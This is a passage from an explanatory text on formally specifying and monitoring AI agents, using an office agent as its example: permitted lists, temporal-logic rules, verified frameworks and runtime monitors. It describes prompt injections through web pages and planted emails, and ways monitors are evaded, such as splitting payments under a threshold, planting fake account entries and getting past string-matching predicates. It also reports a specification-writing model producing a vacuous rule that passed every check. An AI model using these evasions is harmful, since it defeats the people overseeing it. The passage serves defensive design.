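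The most common reply to Rice and Cohen is that nobody needs a detector that works on every program. A company has to verify only the system it is installing, and engineers can design that system so that a proof about it is feasible. The program in Cohen's proof was constructed only to contradict the detector examining it. Monitoring is easier still, because a monitor checks only the run so far. For example, it can check whether the last payment went to an approved account with one lookup.

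The reply is weaker when an agent writes code and asks to run it, because the gatekeeper must then judge programs that nobody designed to be verified. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives an impossibility theorem for this kind of gatekeeping, and a textbook argument shows why we should expect such a result.

A gatekeeper that admits a program only if it can derive the program's safety from a fixed rulebook must turn away some safe programs, provided the rulebook never certifies an unsafe one. Here a program is safe if it satisfies a given safety property whose bad prefixes a computer can recognise. If the rulebook certified every safe program, two searches run side by side could decide whether any program is safe. The first would generate every derivation the rulebook allows and look for a certificate for the program. The second would run the program on every possible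 input, a few steps at a time, and look for a bad prefix. The first would succeed if the program were safe and the second if it were not, so together they would form a decision procedure of the kind that Rice proved impossible.

The gatekeeper still admits nothing unsafe, but it is less useful because it also rejects some harmless programs, and adding rules cannot eliminate these rejections. Rice's and Cohen's results are a good argument against expecting the same system to have both a formal guarantee and complete freedom of action. They are much weaker support for the claim, for which they are sometimes cited, that formal guarantees for AI are hopeless.

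### Default denial

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic case for permitted lists in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. Designers of a large system will give too little thought to some parts of it, and refusing access to those parts by default is safer.

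Saltzer and Schroeder also noticed that mistakes in a list of what is permitted tend to be discovered sooner than mistakes in a list of what is forbidden. If the company forgets to permit mail to its auditor, the auditor will call within the week. But if it forgets to forbid mail to clerks' private addresses, the mail goes through and nobody complains, so mistakes of this kind tend to stay hidden until somebody exploits them.

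In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the security engineer Marcus Ranum included "enumerating badness" as one of the six. He argued that keeping track of legitimate programs was less work than keeping track of malicious ones, since his own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, while an antivirus package of the time detected some 75,000 viruses.

Ranum's comparison carries over to some parts of an agent's work better than others. The office agent has four tools, and the company may have a few hundred approved payees, so both are easy to list. The sentences it might reasonably write to a customer are another matter. A permitted list for the agent could look like this:

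- **Search:** only named courier websites, and only with a postcode and a parcel weight.
- **Open record:** only the record of the customer whose complaint started the run.
- **Send mail:** only to that customer's address on file or to a company address.
- **Pay:** only an approved account, and only up to the amount owed.

This deals with the two Bergs, the clerk's private mailbox and the instruction hidden in the tariff page, although only the recipient rule was written with any of them in mind. The limit on search terms also stops a planted instruction from making the agent type a customer's details into a search box on the attacker's site, which a list of forbidden emails would not have prevented. The sham supplier still gets paid because the finance department approved it.

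The agent may also write anything to Ms Berg, including a promise of €10,000. A permitted list doesn't restrict how the agent carries out the actions on it. Designers therefore have to ask what else each permitted action can do. For example, an agent that is permitted to install software from a shared store may also be able to leave messages there.

### Excluding attacks without naming them

A permitted list is useless if an attacker can take over the software that enforces it. One way is a buffer overflow, in which the attacker sends more input than the program has reserved memory for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the computer may run it as code. There are many such techniques and new ones keep appearing, so a specification that tried to forbid each of them would miss some.

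*The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) argues that a specification can exclude security flaws without mentioning them. Its example is a program that finds the shortest path through a graph, a set of points joined by links. One could prove that the program returns a shortest path, that it returns a path, or only that it returns a list of points in the graph. If the program has a buffer overflow, all three theorems are false, because an attacker could make it return anything. So a proof of even the weakest theorem also shows that no such overflow exists.

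In general form, the argument has three premises:

1. The specification excludes at least one behaviour that the machine is able to produce.
2. An intruder with full control can make the system do anything the machine is able to do.
3. The proof covers every run of the real system, including runs on input that an intruder has crafted.

Suppose some input would give an intruder full control. By the second premise, the intruder could then produce the excluded behaviour, so some run of the system would violate the specification. By the third premise, the proof has shown that no such run exists. Hence no input gives an intruder full control, whatever technique the input relies on.

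The first premise is easy to satisfy, since only a specification that permits everything would fail it. Establishing the third takes most of the work, because a proof about a program's source code gives little assurance about how the program will run if the compiler or the processor has a bug.

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* recommends proving all the layers together, as Chlipala and others did for a lightbulb controlled over the internet. Suppose a programmer assumes that reading the 101st element of a 100-element list returns a harmless default value. The compiler's developers assume that no program ever does this, and let the compiler alter the program arbitrarily if one does. Separate proofs based on these assumptions could both succeed, but a single proof of the whole stack would fail and expose the disagreement. In a single proof, the descriptions of the middle layers serve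 only as steps, so people need to trust only the descriptions at the top and bottom.

The second premise limits the conclusion to full control, but many intruders would be satisfied with partial control. An attacker who can only replace the shortest path with a longer one contradicts only the strongest of the three theorems. Likewise, if the company proves that its system never pays an unapproved account, the proof rules out any takeover that reaches the payment code. It does not rule out an intruder who controls only the mail tool, or who makes the agent pay an approved supplier twice. A weak theorem is enough against buffer overflows, but partial intrusions require a specification that covers much more of what the system does.

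Timing leaks are a harder case for the argument, because the attacker need not change any output. Chlipala cites Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018 that exploit the way processors work ahead of the program they are running. This work affects how long later memory accesses take, and an attacker can infer secrets from the delays. A program under such an attack can still return the right answer every time, so it satisfies a specification that covers only its answers. Chlipala proposes recording the time of every observable action and proving hardware and software together. A specification can then cover the leak, but somebody still has to write the rule that secrets must not affect the times, and that rule is a hyperproperty.

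Learned components are the most serious difficulty for an AI agent. The text hidden in the tariff page gets the language model to use powers that the company gave it, without taking over the computer, and the surrounding software may work correctly throughout. Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will do on every possible web page, so the third premise fails for any specification that depends on the model's choices. The premise can still hold for a specification that the surrounding software enforces regardless of what the model outputs.

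### The model as an arbitrary source of actions

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) constructed a proof of this kind for PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. An agent framework is the ordinary software that receives a model's output and carries out the actions it requests. They worked in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the language model as a procedure with no body. The proof can rely only on this procedure returning some value of a fixed type, Action, which has four variants. It must therefore show that the rules hold for every action the model could request, in any order, however clever or hostile the model is.

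PocketFlow's rules form a small permitted list. The agent may read files only inside a designated folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof treats each rule as a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before a step, a is the action the model requests, e is what happens at the boundary with the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the model requests a file outside the folder, e is an event with no effect.

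The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. The abstract one specifies what should happen at the boundary, and the concrete one describes how PocketFlow's code handles each request. Dafny first checks that every sequence of actions in the abstract description satisfies the rules. It then checks that the two descriptions start in matching states, and that every concrete step has a matching abstract step that keeps the states matched. Finally, it checks that a concrete step satisfies the rules whenever its matching abstract step does. By induction, every step of every concrete run satisfies the rules.

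Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the code in one to three seconds. Dafny also translated the verified code into Python for use. When Moon and Varshney gave this Python code a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, only permitted events occurred.

The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the verified code. The proof assumes this condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. A direct call to the operating system would bypass the rules, as would a flaw in the Python runtime or the hardware. Chlipala's argument therefore applies only to the part of the system that the proof covers. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach, as a second line of defence.

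The proof cannot cover rules about meaning, such as a rule against deceiving customers, because its predicates refer only to actions, their arguments, events and states. For the office agent, it could enforce the list of payees but could not recognise customer data in the text of an email. A designer can partly make up for this with a cruder rule, such as allowing the agent, once it has opened Ms Berg's record, to send mail only to her or to the company for the rest of the run. This rule stops the agent from emailing "our client in Leeds is late again" to an outsider, without anyone having to interpret the sentence, but it also stops the agent from writing to the courier about her parcel.

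The strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the actions are. If one of them is "run this command in a shell" (a shell is a program that executes any instruction typed into it), the rules can control whether the agent uses the shell but very little of what it does there. Moon and Varshney accept that such an action "collapses the guarantee". PocketFlow also has only four variants, fewer than is usual in commercial frameworks, and it is not yet known how well the method works with dozens.

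The experiment also produced a rule that excluded nothing. In one comparison, the model writing the specification had access to the agent's code and identified that the template had no field for this agent's sensitive effect, and it left the nearest field empty. The rule about that field was then true of every run because it had nothing to apply to. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automated checks that Moon and Varshney had added to catch poor specifications.

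### Proofs about the permissions themselves

Long permitted lists also cause problems, because entries that are reasonable separately can be unsafe together. For example, the office agent may mail any company address. If clerks can also register new company addresses, a clerk can register an alias that forwards everything to a private mailbox, and the agent would be permitted to mail it.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, includes a tool for finding such combinations. Each sandbox has a supervisor, separate from the agent's workload, that checks outgoing network requests against a policy. The supervisor can let the agent read from a service but not write to it, and it keeps real passwords out of the agent's reach. The tool, a policy prover separate from the supervisor, uses formal logic to verify what permissions a policy grants.

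According to its documentation, one such tool, *Policy Prover*, translates the policy into constraints for Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. It then checks whether the policy permits any concrete case that is dangerous, so that the administrator can find it before an agent does. For example, an entry in a permitted list may allow far too much because it covers a whole range of network ports, or a second setting may make a read-only folder writable.

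Proof can also catch errors introduced when people edit a list. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier that checks whether two versions of an access rule are equivalent. Its example is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. If an edit meant to tidy up the rule leaves the production check applying only to port 80, port 443 is open everywhere. A test suite that never tries port 443 outside production would miss this.

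Using a policy prover still requires a forbidden list, because somebody has to specify what counts as dangerous. The list has a less demanding role here. If the designer forgets a dangerous case, the permitted list may still exclude it, but the prover will not confirm that it does.

The layers beneath the permissions also need guarantees, which are easier to get where the software rarely changes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for data centres that run AI models behind strict partitions and one-way data links, with formal methods to support the guarantees. RAND considers the design buildable today and recommends it for national security and emergency response. The design would be a poor fit for an office agent that needs the open web.

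*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build software for serving language models with machine-checked guarantees. One aim is to keep customers who share a processor isolated from each other. Keystone relies on AI for much of the proof work that used to make such projects slow. A separate program reduces the risk of this by rejecting incorrect proofs, but it cannot check whether the theorem was the right one to prove.

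### The cost of permitted lists in open-ended work

Permitted lists suit work that people can describe in advance. If the courier moves its tariff to a new website, the office agent cannot correct delivery charges until somebody updates the list. A customer may also make a reasonable request that no entry covers, such as asking for an invoice in a different currency. Designers sometimes use recorded normal runs as a permitted list, but a departure from those runs may only mean that a new kind of customer has appeared. Dantas and colleagues also found in their review that blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee that the agent then finishes the job safely.

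Letting the list of permitted actions grow can reduce the number of legitimate requests it blocks. According to NVIDIA, when OpenShell blocks an agent, the agent can propose a change to the policy, and a person decides whether to accept it. This works well if proposals are rare. If 2% of the office agent's 10,000 weekly requests are blocked, someone has to judge 200 proposals a week, about 40 every working day. People who approve 40 sensible proposals a day are likely to approve the next one without much thought. An attacker who can influence what the agent proposes will try to exploit this, and each careless approval remains in the policy.

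For agents that write software or do research, even a growing list of permitted actions may be impractical. Their work consists largely of running commands that nobody has run before, so they need something close to a shell, and a list that permits a shell excludes little. The usual compromise is to let the agent do anything inside a sandbox that contains no secrets or passwords, and to apply the list only to what enters or leaves the sandbox, such as which sites the agent can contact and how much data it can send. This gives a much weaker guarantee, because the agent can still write harmful code that a person later copies out of the sandbox and installs.

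The office agent doesn't need that much freedom. Its payees, recipients, records and websites are few enough to list, and mistakes there are expensive, so denying everything else by default is worth an occasional telephone call from the auditor. The text of its emails is too varied for a permitted list, so the company has to use prohibitions instead, such as a rule against promising a refund larger than the amount owed, and accept that the list will have gaps.

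## Writing a forbidden behaviour as a logical formula

The company's permitted list and its prohibitions are still English sentences, which people can read in different ways. "At most €5,000 a day" could refer to a calendar day or to any period of 24 hours. An agent that pays €5,000 at 23:50 and another €5,000 at 00:10 keeps to the limit on the first reading but breaks it on the second. Whoever writes the limit as a formula has to choose between these readings, because a formula has only one.

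Logics differ in what a formula can refer to. Some rules need only the current state. Others need the earlier steps of the run, amounts and clock times, a second run for comparison, or the frequency of an event across all runs. Five rules for the office agent cover this range:

- The log rule: nothing ever deletes the agent's log.
- The approval rule: the agent makes a payment above €1,000 only if the finance department approved it earlier.
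- The daily limit: the agent's payments in any 24 hours total at most €5,000.
- The secrecy rule: nothing that outsiders see depends on a customer's record.
- The leak bound: the probability that a run leaks customer data is at most 1 in 10,000.

### The log rule: a condition on every state

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state of a run. The log rule is an invariant:

□ exists(log)

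The box □ means "at every step", and exists(log) is true in any state where the log file is present. Invariants are the easiest rules to check because a checker needs to look only at the current state.

A designer might instead forbid the event, with □ ¬delete(log), where ¬ means "not". This formula can miss a deletion if its predicate doesn't recognise the command. For example, one rule in *Soteria* forbids destructive terminal commands, and its predicate tests whether the command contains one of four strings, such as "rm -rf". The command "rm audit.log" deletes the log but contains none of the four. The formula about states covers every way of losing the file, but a monitor can detect the violation only after the deletion, whereas it can test a command before it runs.

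Both formulas also accept an agent that overwrites the log with an empty file. To exclude this, the designer can require the log at each step to be a prefix of the log at the next step. The agent can then add entries but never remove or change existing ones.

### The approval rule: what must have happened earlier

Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic into computer science in 1977 to reason about the order of events in a program. Its operators turn a statement about one step into a statement about a whole run. The original operators concern the present and the future, and later versions added counterparts for the past.

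| Symbol | True at a step when |
|---|---|
| □ A (always) | A holds now and at every later step |
| ◇ A (eventually) | A holds now or at some later step |
| X A (next) | A holds at the next step |
| A U B (until) | B holds now or later, and A holds at every step before that |
| ◆ A (once) | A holds now or held at some earlier step |
| A S B (since) | B holds now or held earlier, and A has held at every step since |

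With → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ∀ for "for every", the approval rule becomes:

□ ∀p ∀a ( pay(p, a) ∧ a > 1000 → ◆ approve(p, a) )

At every step, if the agent pays an amount a above €1,000 to a payee p, then the finance department has approved a payment of that amount to that payee.

The variables p and a tie the approval to the payment. Without them, one approval would permit every later payment to anyone. The general rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed on stored runs have this weakness. In run 395, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation of a deletion and then deletes. The monitor receives only the facts that the run contained an approval and then a destructive action. It would have received the same facts if the agent had asked about one entry and deleted another.

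The formula still has two gaps. An approval never expires, even if the finance department withdraws it an hour later. The "since" operator fixes this, if the designer replaces ◆ approve(p, a) with:

¬withdraw(p, a) S approve(p, a)

Kekatos and colleagues use the same pattern for a building's heating. The agent may set a temperature above 28 degrees only if somebody has switched maintenance mode on and nobody has switched it off since. The other gap is that one approval covers any number of identical payments. The designer can close it by numbering the invoices and forbidding a second payment for the same invoice number.

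Where nobody records approvals, a rule can rely on other parts of the history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, send money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier who appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of a planted email. A rule about the last call alone cannot separate these runs, but this one can:

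□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ known(p) )

Here known(p) is true when p appears as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. This definition is weak because an attacker can also write into the history. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a line formatted like an account entry, the payee became "known" in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. They then redefined known(p) to be true only when p was returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. After that, the planted lines had no effect, although an attacker who controls the bank's lookup tool could still get past the rule.

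### The daily limit: amounts and clock time

Temporal operators on their own cover order but not duration. Metric temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator, so that ◆[0, 24h] A means that A held at some point in the last 24 hours. The daily limit also needs a sum:

□ ( the sum of a over all (i, a) with ◆[0, 24h] pay(i, a) is at most 5000 )

In this formula, the number i identifies the payment. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier €5,400 without approval, and the agent splits the amount into six payments.

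| Time | Payment | Above €1,000? | Total over the last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | €900 | no | €900 |
| 10:00 | €900 | no | €1,800 |
| 11:00 | €900 | no | €2,700 |
| 12:00 | €900 | no | €3,600 |
| 13:00 | €900 | no | €4,500 |
| 14:00 | €900 | no | €5,400 |

The trace satisfies the approval rule because the rule has the form "if a payment is above €1,000, then …", and no payment here is above €1,000. The daily limit holds for the first five payments and fails at the sixth. The steps up to 14:00 are a bad prefix, and a monitor that checks the total before each payment would block the sixth. If the agent waited until 09:30 the next morning to make the sixth payment, the first would have left the window, the total would be €4,500, and the payment would go through.

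The payment number is easy to leave out, but the formula is nearly useless without it, because "once" checks only whether something happened, not how many times. If the predicate were pay(p, a), all six payments would make the same fact true, that the agent has paid this supplier €900 in the last 24 hours, and the sum would be €900. Kekatos and colleagues have a rule that flags the third time an agent operates the same device within six hours, and their log includes a number for each operation. Device 7 has operations 1, 2 and 3 at hours 0, 2 and 5, so the monitor reports a violation at hour 5.

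### The secrecy rule: comparing two runs

A journalist asks the company whether Ms Berg is still a customer. If her record is unremarkable, the agent answers "I can't comment." If her record mentions a lawsuit, the agent answers "Please contact our legal department." Neither answer contains anything from her record, and either would be acceptable from an agent that always gave it. But a journalist who knows how the agent behaves can tell from the answer whether there is a lawsuit.

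No set of acceptable traces can exclude this agent without also excluding harmless agents. An agent that always answers "I can't comment" leaks nothing, so the set must contain its traces, including the one where there is no lawsuit. An agent that always refers people to the legal department also leaks nothing, so the set must contain its traces, including the one where there is a lawsuit. The leaking agent produces exactly those two traces, so it would pass.

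The secrecy rule has to compare runs instead. For Ms Berg's record it can read:

∀π ∀π′ ( □ (in_π = in_π′) → □ (out_π = out_π′) )

The symbols π and π′ stand for any two runs of the system. "In" is everything the agent receives apart from Ms Berg's data, and "out" is everything that outsiders can observe. Two runs that differ only in her data must look the same from outside. Ordinary temporal logic cannot express this, because its formulas refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds the quantifiers over runs.

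In 1982, before the notation existed, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for systems whose users have different security clearances. It requires that deleting every command given by users with high clearance makes no difference to what users with low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider restate this as a condition on the set of all the system's traces, which makes it a hyperproperty. For every trace in the set, the set must also contain one with no secret inputs and the same public events.

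Language models complicate this because they normally choose their words partly at random. Two runs with the same record can produce differently worded answers, so the formula above would reject a harmless agent. The designer can treat the random numbers as another input and hold them equal in both runs. A weaker alternative, generalized noninterference, requires only that whatever outsiders see in one run could also have occurred with any other secret. An agent can meet this requirement and still mention the legal department in 99% of runs with a lawsuit and 1% of runs without one, which lets the journalist make a very good guess about whether there is a lawsuit.

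Removing some of a system's possible runs can make it violate weaker versions of this kind of hyperproperty, which can never happen with an ordinary property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If the first two options are removed, the system does nothing it could not do before, but it reveals the secret every time. So a filter that blocks some of an agent's answers could create a leak.

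The two-run formula is easier to work with because an engineer can run two copies of the system side by side with different records and treat the pair as a single system. "The outputs have never differed" is then an invariant of the pair, and ordinary methods for proving invariants apply. A tester can make a similar comparison by replaying the journalist's question with a dummy record.

The rule is too strict for the office agent, because the courier needs Ms Berg's address and what the courier sees will depend on it. The designer has to define an exception for the address, and probably several more, each of which is a permitted leak.

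### The leak bound: a condition on all runs together

The leak bound uses a probability operator:

P( ◇ leak ) ≤ 1/10,000

No single run can violate this formula. A system may satisfy it despite having leaked in the past, or violate it without ever having leaked. Clarkson and Schneider make the same distinction for response times. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be below one second is a property of traces, but requiring the mean over all runs to be below one second is not, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

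The bound applies to each run, so it may be less strict than it sounds. If an agent leaks at exactly the maximum rate allowed and handles 10,000 requests a week, the chance of at least one leak in a given week is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the company wants at most a 1% chance of any leak in a year, it needs a bound of about 1 in 52 million.

The designer must also say where the inputs come from, since otherwise the probability has no definite value. An average over ordinary mail means little once an attacker can choose the input, so a designer who is worried about attackers should require the bound for every environment E that the threat model allows:

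∀E: P_E( ◇ leak ) ≤ 1/10,000

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Monitors that can only halt a run enforce nothing but safety properties. Schneider derives this limit from three conditions that any rule enforced by such a monitor must meet:

1. The rule judges each run on its own, because the monitor sees only one run.
2. If the run so far is unacceptable, every continuation of it is unacceptable too. The run might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation stand in the hope that a later step will repair it.
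3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never act.

The log rule, the approval rule and the daily limit meet all three. The secrecy rule and the leak bound fail the first.

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, which read a run one step at a time and reject it if they have no permitted move for the next step. For the rule against sending anything after reading a file, the automaton starts in a state that allows any step, and the first file read moves it to a second state with no move for "send". An automaton for the approval rule must store which payments the finance department has approved, and one for the daily limit must store the last 24 hours of payments.

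Several such monitors can run together and enforce all their rules at once, so the company can give each rule its own monitor. When a monitor cannot enforce a rule, it can enforce a stricter one instead. For example, the rule that the agent may email only Ms Berg and the company once it has opened her record also stops the answer to the journalist. Schneider points out that, in the extreme case, a rule that rejects every run enforces every other rule.

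Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's setting by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. "Every customer gets a reply within two working days" is a safety property, but when the deadline arrives there is no action to block, and halting the agent only makes a reply less likely. Similarly, if a direct debit that the bank collects by itself counts towards the daily limit, the monitor may detect the total going over €5,000 without being able to stop it.

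Monitors that can edit a run can enforce more rules than monitors that can only halt it. Suppose every payment must have a matching entry in the log. A run might stop after a payment but before its entry, which would break the rule, so a monitor that can only halt would have to forbid all payments. An edit automaton can hold back actions the agent attempts and insert actions of its own. It can therefore enforce this rule, even though the rule is not a safety property. It holds the payment until the agent tries to write the entry, then carries out both. If the agent never tries to write the entry, the payment is never made.

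Holding actions back works only if the agent can continue without their results. If the log entry has to include the bank's confirmation number, the agent cannot write it until the payment has gone through, though the monitor could write the entry itself. Inserted actions can also satisfy a rule's wording but not its purpose. For example, an automatic "we have received your message" fulfils "every customer eventually gets a reply" unless the designer has defined "reply" more carefully. Since an edit automaton still processes one run at a time, editing gives it no direct way to check the secrecy rule or the leak bound.

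Monitors for language-model agents usually block a single call rather than halt the run. This helps in practice because the monitor can return a reason and the model can try something else, though in Schneider's analysis, replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one makes no material difference to what a monitor can enforce. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor, ContrAgent, that can block a call, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass it to a person. When a rule requires a particular next action, ContrAgent prompts the agent for that action and rejects any other. When a required action has no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and reports a failure if the agent still doesn't take it.

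Another way around Schneider's limit is to check the agent's plan before it acts. In *Soteria*, the agent first writes a plan in a small programming language, and a verifier checks every execution path through it before the agent calls any tool. The verifier can therefore reject a plan if some execution path writes a file without reading it back afterwards. A monitor would detect this only at the end of the run. Plans cannot contain loops. In Soteria's default mode, the agent can depart from the plan, so a monitor still checks each tool call. A strict mode permits only the calls that the plan allows at each point.

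### What the rule languages of 2026 can state

*Soteria* has two kinds of rule. A tool contract concerns a single call. For a payment tool, it might require a positive amount and a valid payment method beforehand, and a confirmation number afterwards. If a tool's result breaks its contract, the system aborts the run, because the checks on the plan relied on that contract. Policy rules are first-order formulas, which means that they can quantify over things, in this case over the calls in the trace. With ∃ for "there is" and ≺ for "comes before", the approval rule is:

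∀c: Pay. c.amount > 1000 → ∃c′: Approve. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.payee = c.payee ∧ c′.amount = c.amount

The language also has a value-flow symbol, ⇝, for "this input depends on that output". One example requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. For the office agent, a designer could forbid mailing outsiders any text that depends on the result of opening a record. This rule catches a summary of the record if the system tracks the dependence through the model. It can miss the answer to the journalist if the plan branches on whether there is a lawsuit and then picks one of two fixed answers. A variable that receives a fixed text has no recorded dependence on anything, so neither answer counts as derived from the record.

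The daily limit is difficult to write in this language. Some of the published rules count items within one call, such as a rule allowing at most three gift cards per booking, but none adds up amounts across calls, and the trace contains no clock times. A designer could forbid any six payments that total more than €5,000, then any seven, and so on. If the agent can make payments as small as one cent, the list has to continue to 500,001 payments.

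The airline rules in *Soteria* suggest a better way. To check "within 24 hours of booking", they require the agent to call a tool that returns the number of hours. The company could likewise provide a tool that returns the total paid in the last 24 hours, and require an earlier call to it whose result, plus the new payment, is at most €5,000. This rule still accepts all six payments of €900, because the agent can call the tool once at 08:55, get zero, and rely on that result all day. The rule must also require that no other payment occurred between the tool call and the payment it justifies.

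Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, offer a more restricted language, built from six forms that recur in the written instructions for agents:

- absence: a step never happens;
- precedence: a step happens only after another;
- response: a step has to follow another;
- bounded response: it has to follow within a set number of events;
- resolution: the end of the run has to leave the matter settled, and a later attempt replaces an earlier one;
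- until: after a trigger, a step is forbidden until something resolves the trigger.

For requirements outside these forms, a designer can combine "always", "at some earlier point" and "at some later point" freely. VIGIL turns the run so far and the proposed call into a list of facts and gives them to a solver together with the rule. If the facts and the rule contradict each other, the solver returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts, which identifies the call at fault. The facts also include what did not happen, which VIGIL takes to be anything missing from the trace. This is sound only if the trace is complete, and a deletion inside a script that the agent runs does not appear in it.

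The approval rule is a precedence:

prec( pay ∧ amount ∈ S ∧ payee = x, approve ∧ payee = x )

The language has no "greater than", so S has to be the set of amounts above €1,000 that occur in the run. A statement can link its two steps through one shared value, here the payee. Adding a second statement that links them through the amount does not ensure that a single approval matches both values. If the finance department approves €12,000 for supplier A and €1,200 for supplier B, and the agent then pays €12,000 to supplier B, the run satisfies both statements because one earlier approval matches the payee and another matches the amount. The designer would need an approval number that fixes payee and amount together. VIGIL cannot express the daily limit directly because it has no sums and its bounds count events rather than hours.

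MonPoly, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used, is older than language-model agents. Its language, metric first-order temporal logic, combines variables, temporal operators and time intervals, and MonPoly adds counts and sums. It covers the log rule, the approval rule and the daily limit. Designers write the violation rather than the rule:

pay(p, a) ∧ a > 1000 ∧ ¬◆ approve(p, a)

At each step, MonPoly lists the payees and amounts that make the formula true. The first part of the formula restricts these to payments that the agent makes, so the list is finite. Without it, the monitor would have to list every pair of payee and amount that has no approval, which is impossible because there are infinitely many.

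MonPoly requires traces with real timestamps, and none of the three agent benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined has them. They demonstrated the timed rules on logs they had written themselves. One rule allows data to be exported only if consent was given in the previous 24 hours. In the log for this rule, consent is given at hours 0 and 50, and data is exported at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly flags only the export at hour 48.

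| Rule | *Soteria* | VIGIL | MonPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Approval rule, tied to payee and amount | yes | only with an approval number | yes |
| Daily limit | only with a tool that returns the total | not directly | yes |
| Secrecy rule | partly, through value flow | no | no |
| Leak bound | no | no | no |

ContrAgent falls between VIGIL and MonPoly in how it handles quantities, keeping counters for each session and comparing them with fixed bounds. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the agent has approval for a refund but proposes $50 when the limit is $42, and the monitor rejects the call before any money moves. But a counter that restarts with each session only limits the amount per session, so a clerk who opens three sessions in a day could get three times that amount.

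All four languages rely on something outside the logic, often a text match, to define their predicates. Kekatos and colleagues recognised approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", short for "acknowledge". Because "Slack", the name of a messaging service, also contains "ack", their first version counted unrelated Slack tools as approvals.

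## Defining unexpected behaviour

The five rules for the office agent all concern behaviour that somebody had already thought of. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) give an example that a designer would probably not think of, in which a self-driving golf cart repeats its route so precisely that it wears a track in the grass. A person watching the cart may well notice the track, but an automatic test would not check for it because no requirement mentions grass. Simulations produce far more runs than people can watch, so it would help if a program could detect such behaviour. Harel and colleagues think this looks impossible without "an adequate specification of unexpected behavior".

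A designer can define unexpected behaviour by specifying what people do expect and counting everything else as unexpected. This avoids specifying the unexpected behaviour itself, which sounds circular because behaviour that somebody has specified is no longer unexpected. One option is to use the system's specification as the record of what people expect. Harel and colleagues want tools that report any behaviour the specification doesn't classify as required, forbidden or allowed. Such a tool adds nothing if the specification is a list of permitted behaviours, since everything not on the list is already excluded. With a short list of prohibitions, the tool would report almost everything the agent does, including how it greets customers.

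Researchers have therefore used other references: what would have happened without the agent, what the system usually does, and the conditions its designers had in mind. In the golf cart example, only the first is likely to detect the track in the grass.

### Change against a baseline

A negative side effect is unintended harm that a system causes while doing something else. In *Negative side effects*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish a clumsy agent that breaks things around it from a very capable one that uses up resources others need. A designer could add each such harm to the agent's objective, but the harm would then be part of the specification and no longer a side effect in the original sense. Impact measures penalise change in general, so the designer does not have to list each harm.

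In the scheme of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives this total reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s₁′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state after the action, s₁′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose little reward, but an agent making an omelette must break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty.

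Krakovna and colleagues measure the distance by what the agent can no longer bring about. R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot, and a discount can lower it for states that take many steps to reach. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

An agent that breaks a hundred vases loses access to more states than an agent that breaks one, so it receives a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, gives both agents the maximum penalty.

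Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could still expect to collect, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the resulting reward are:

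Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

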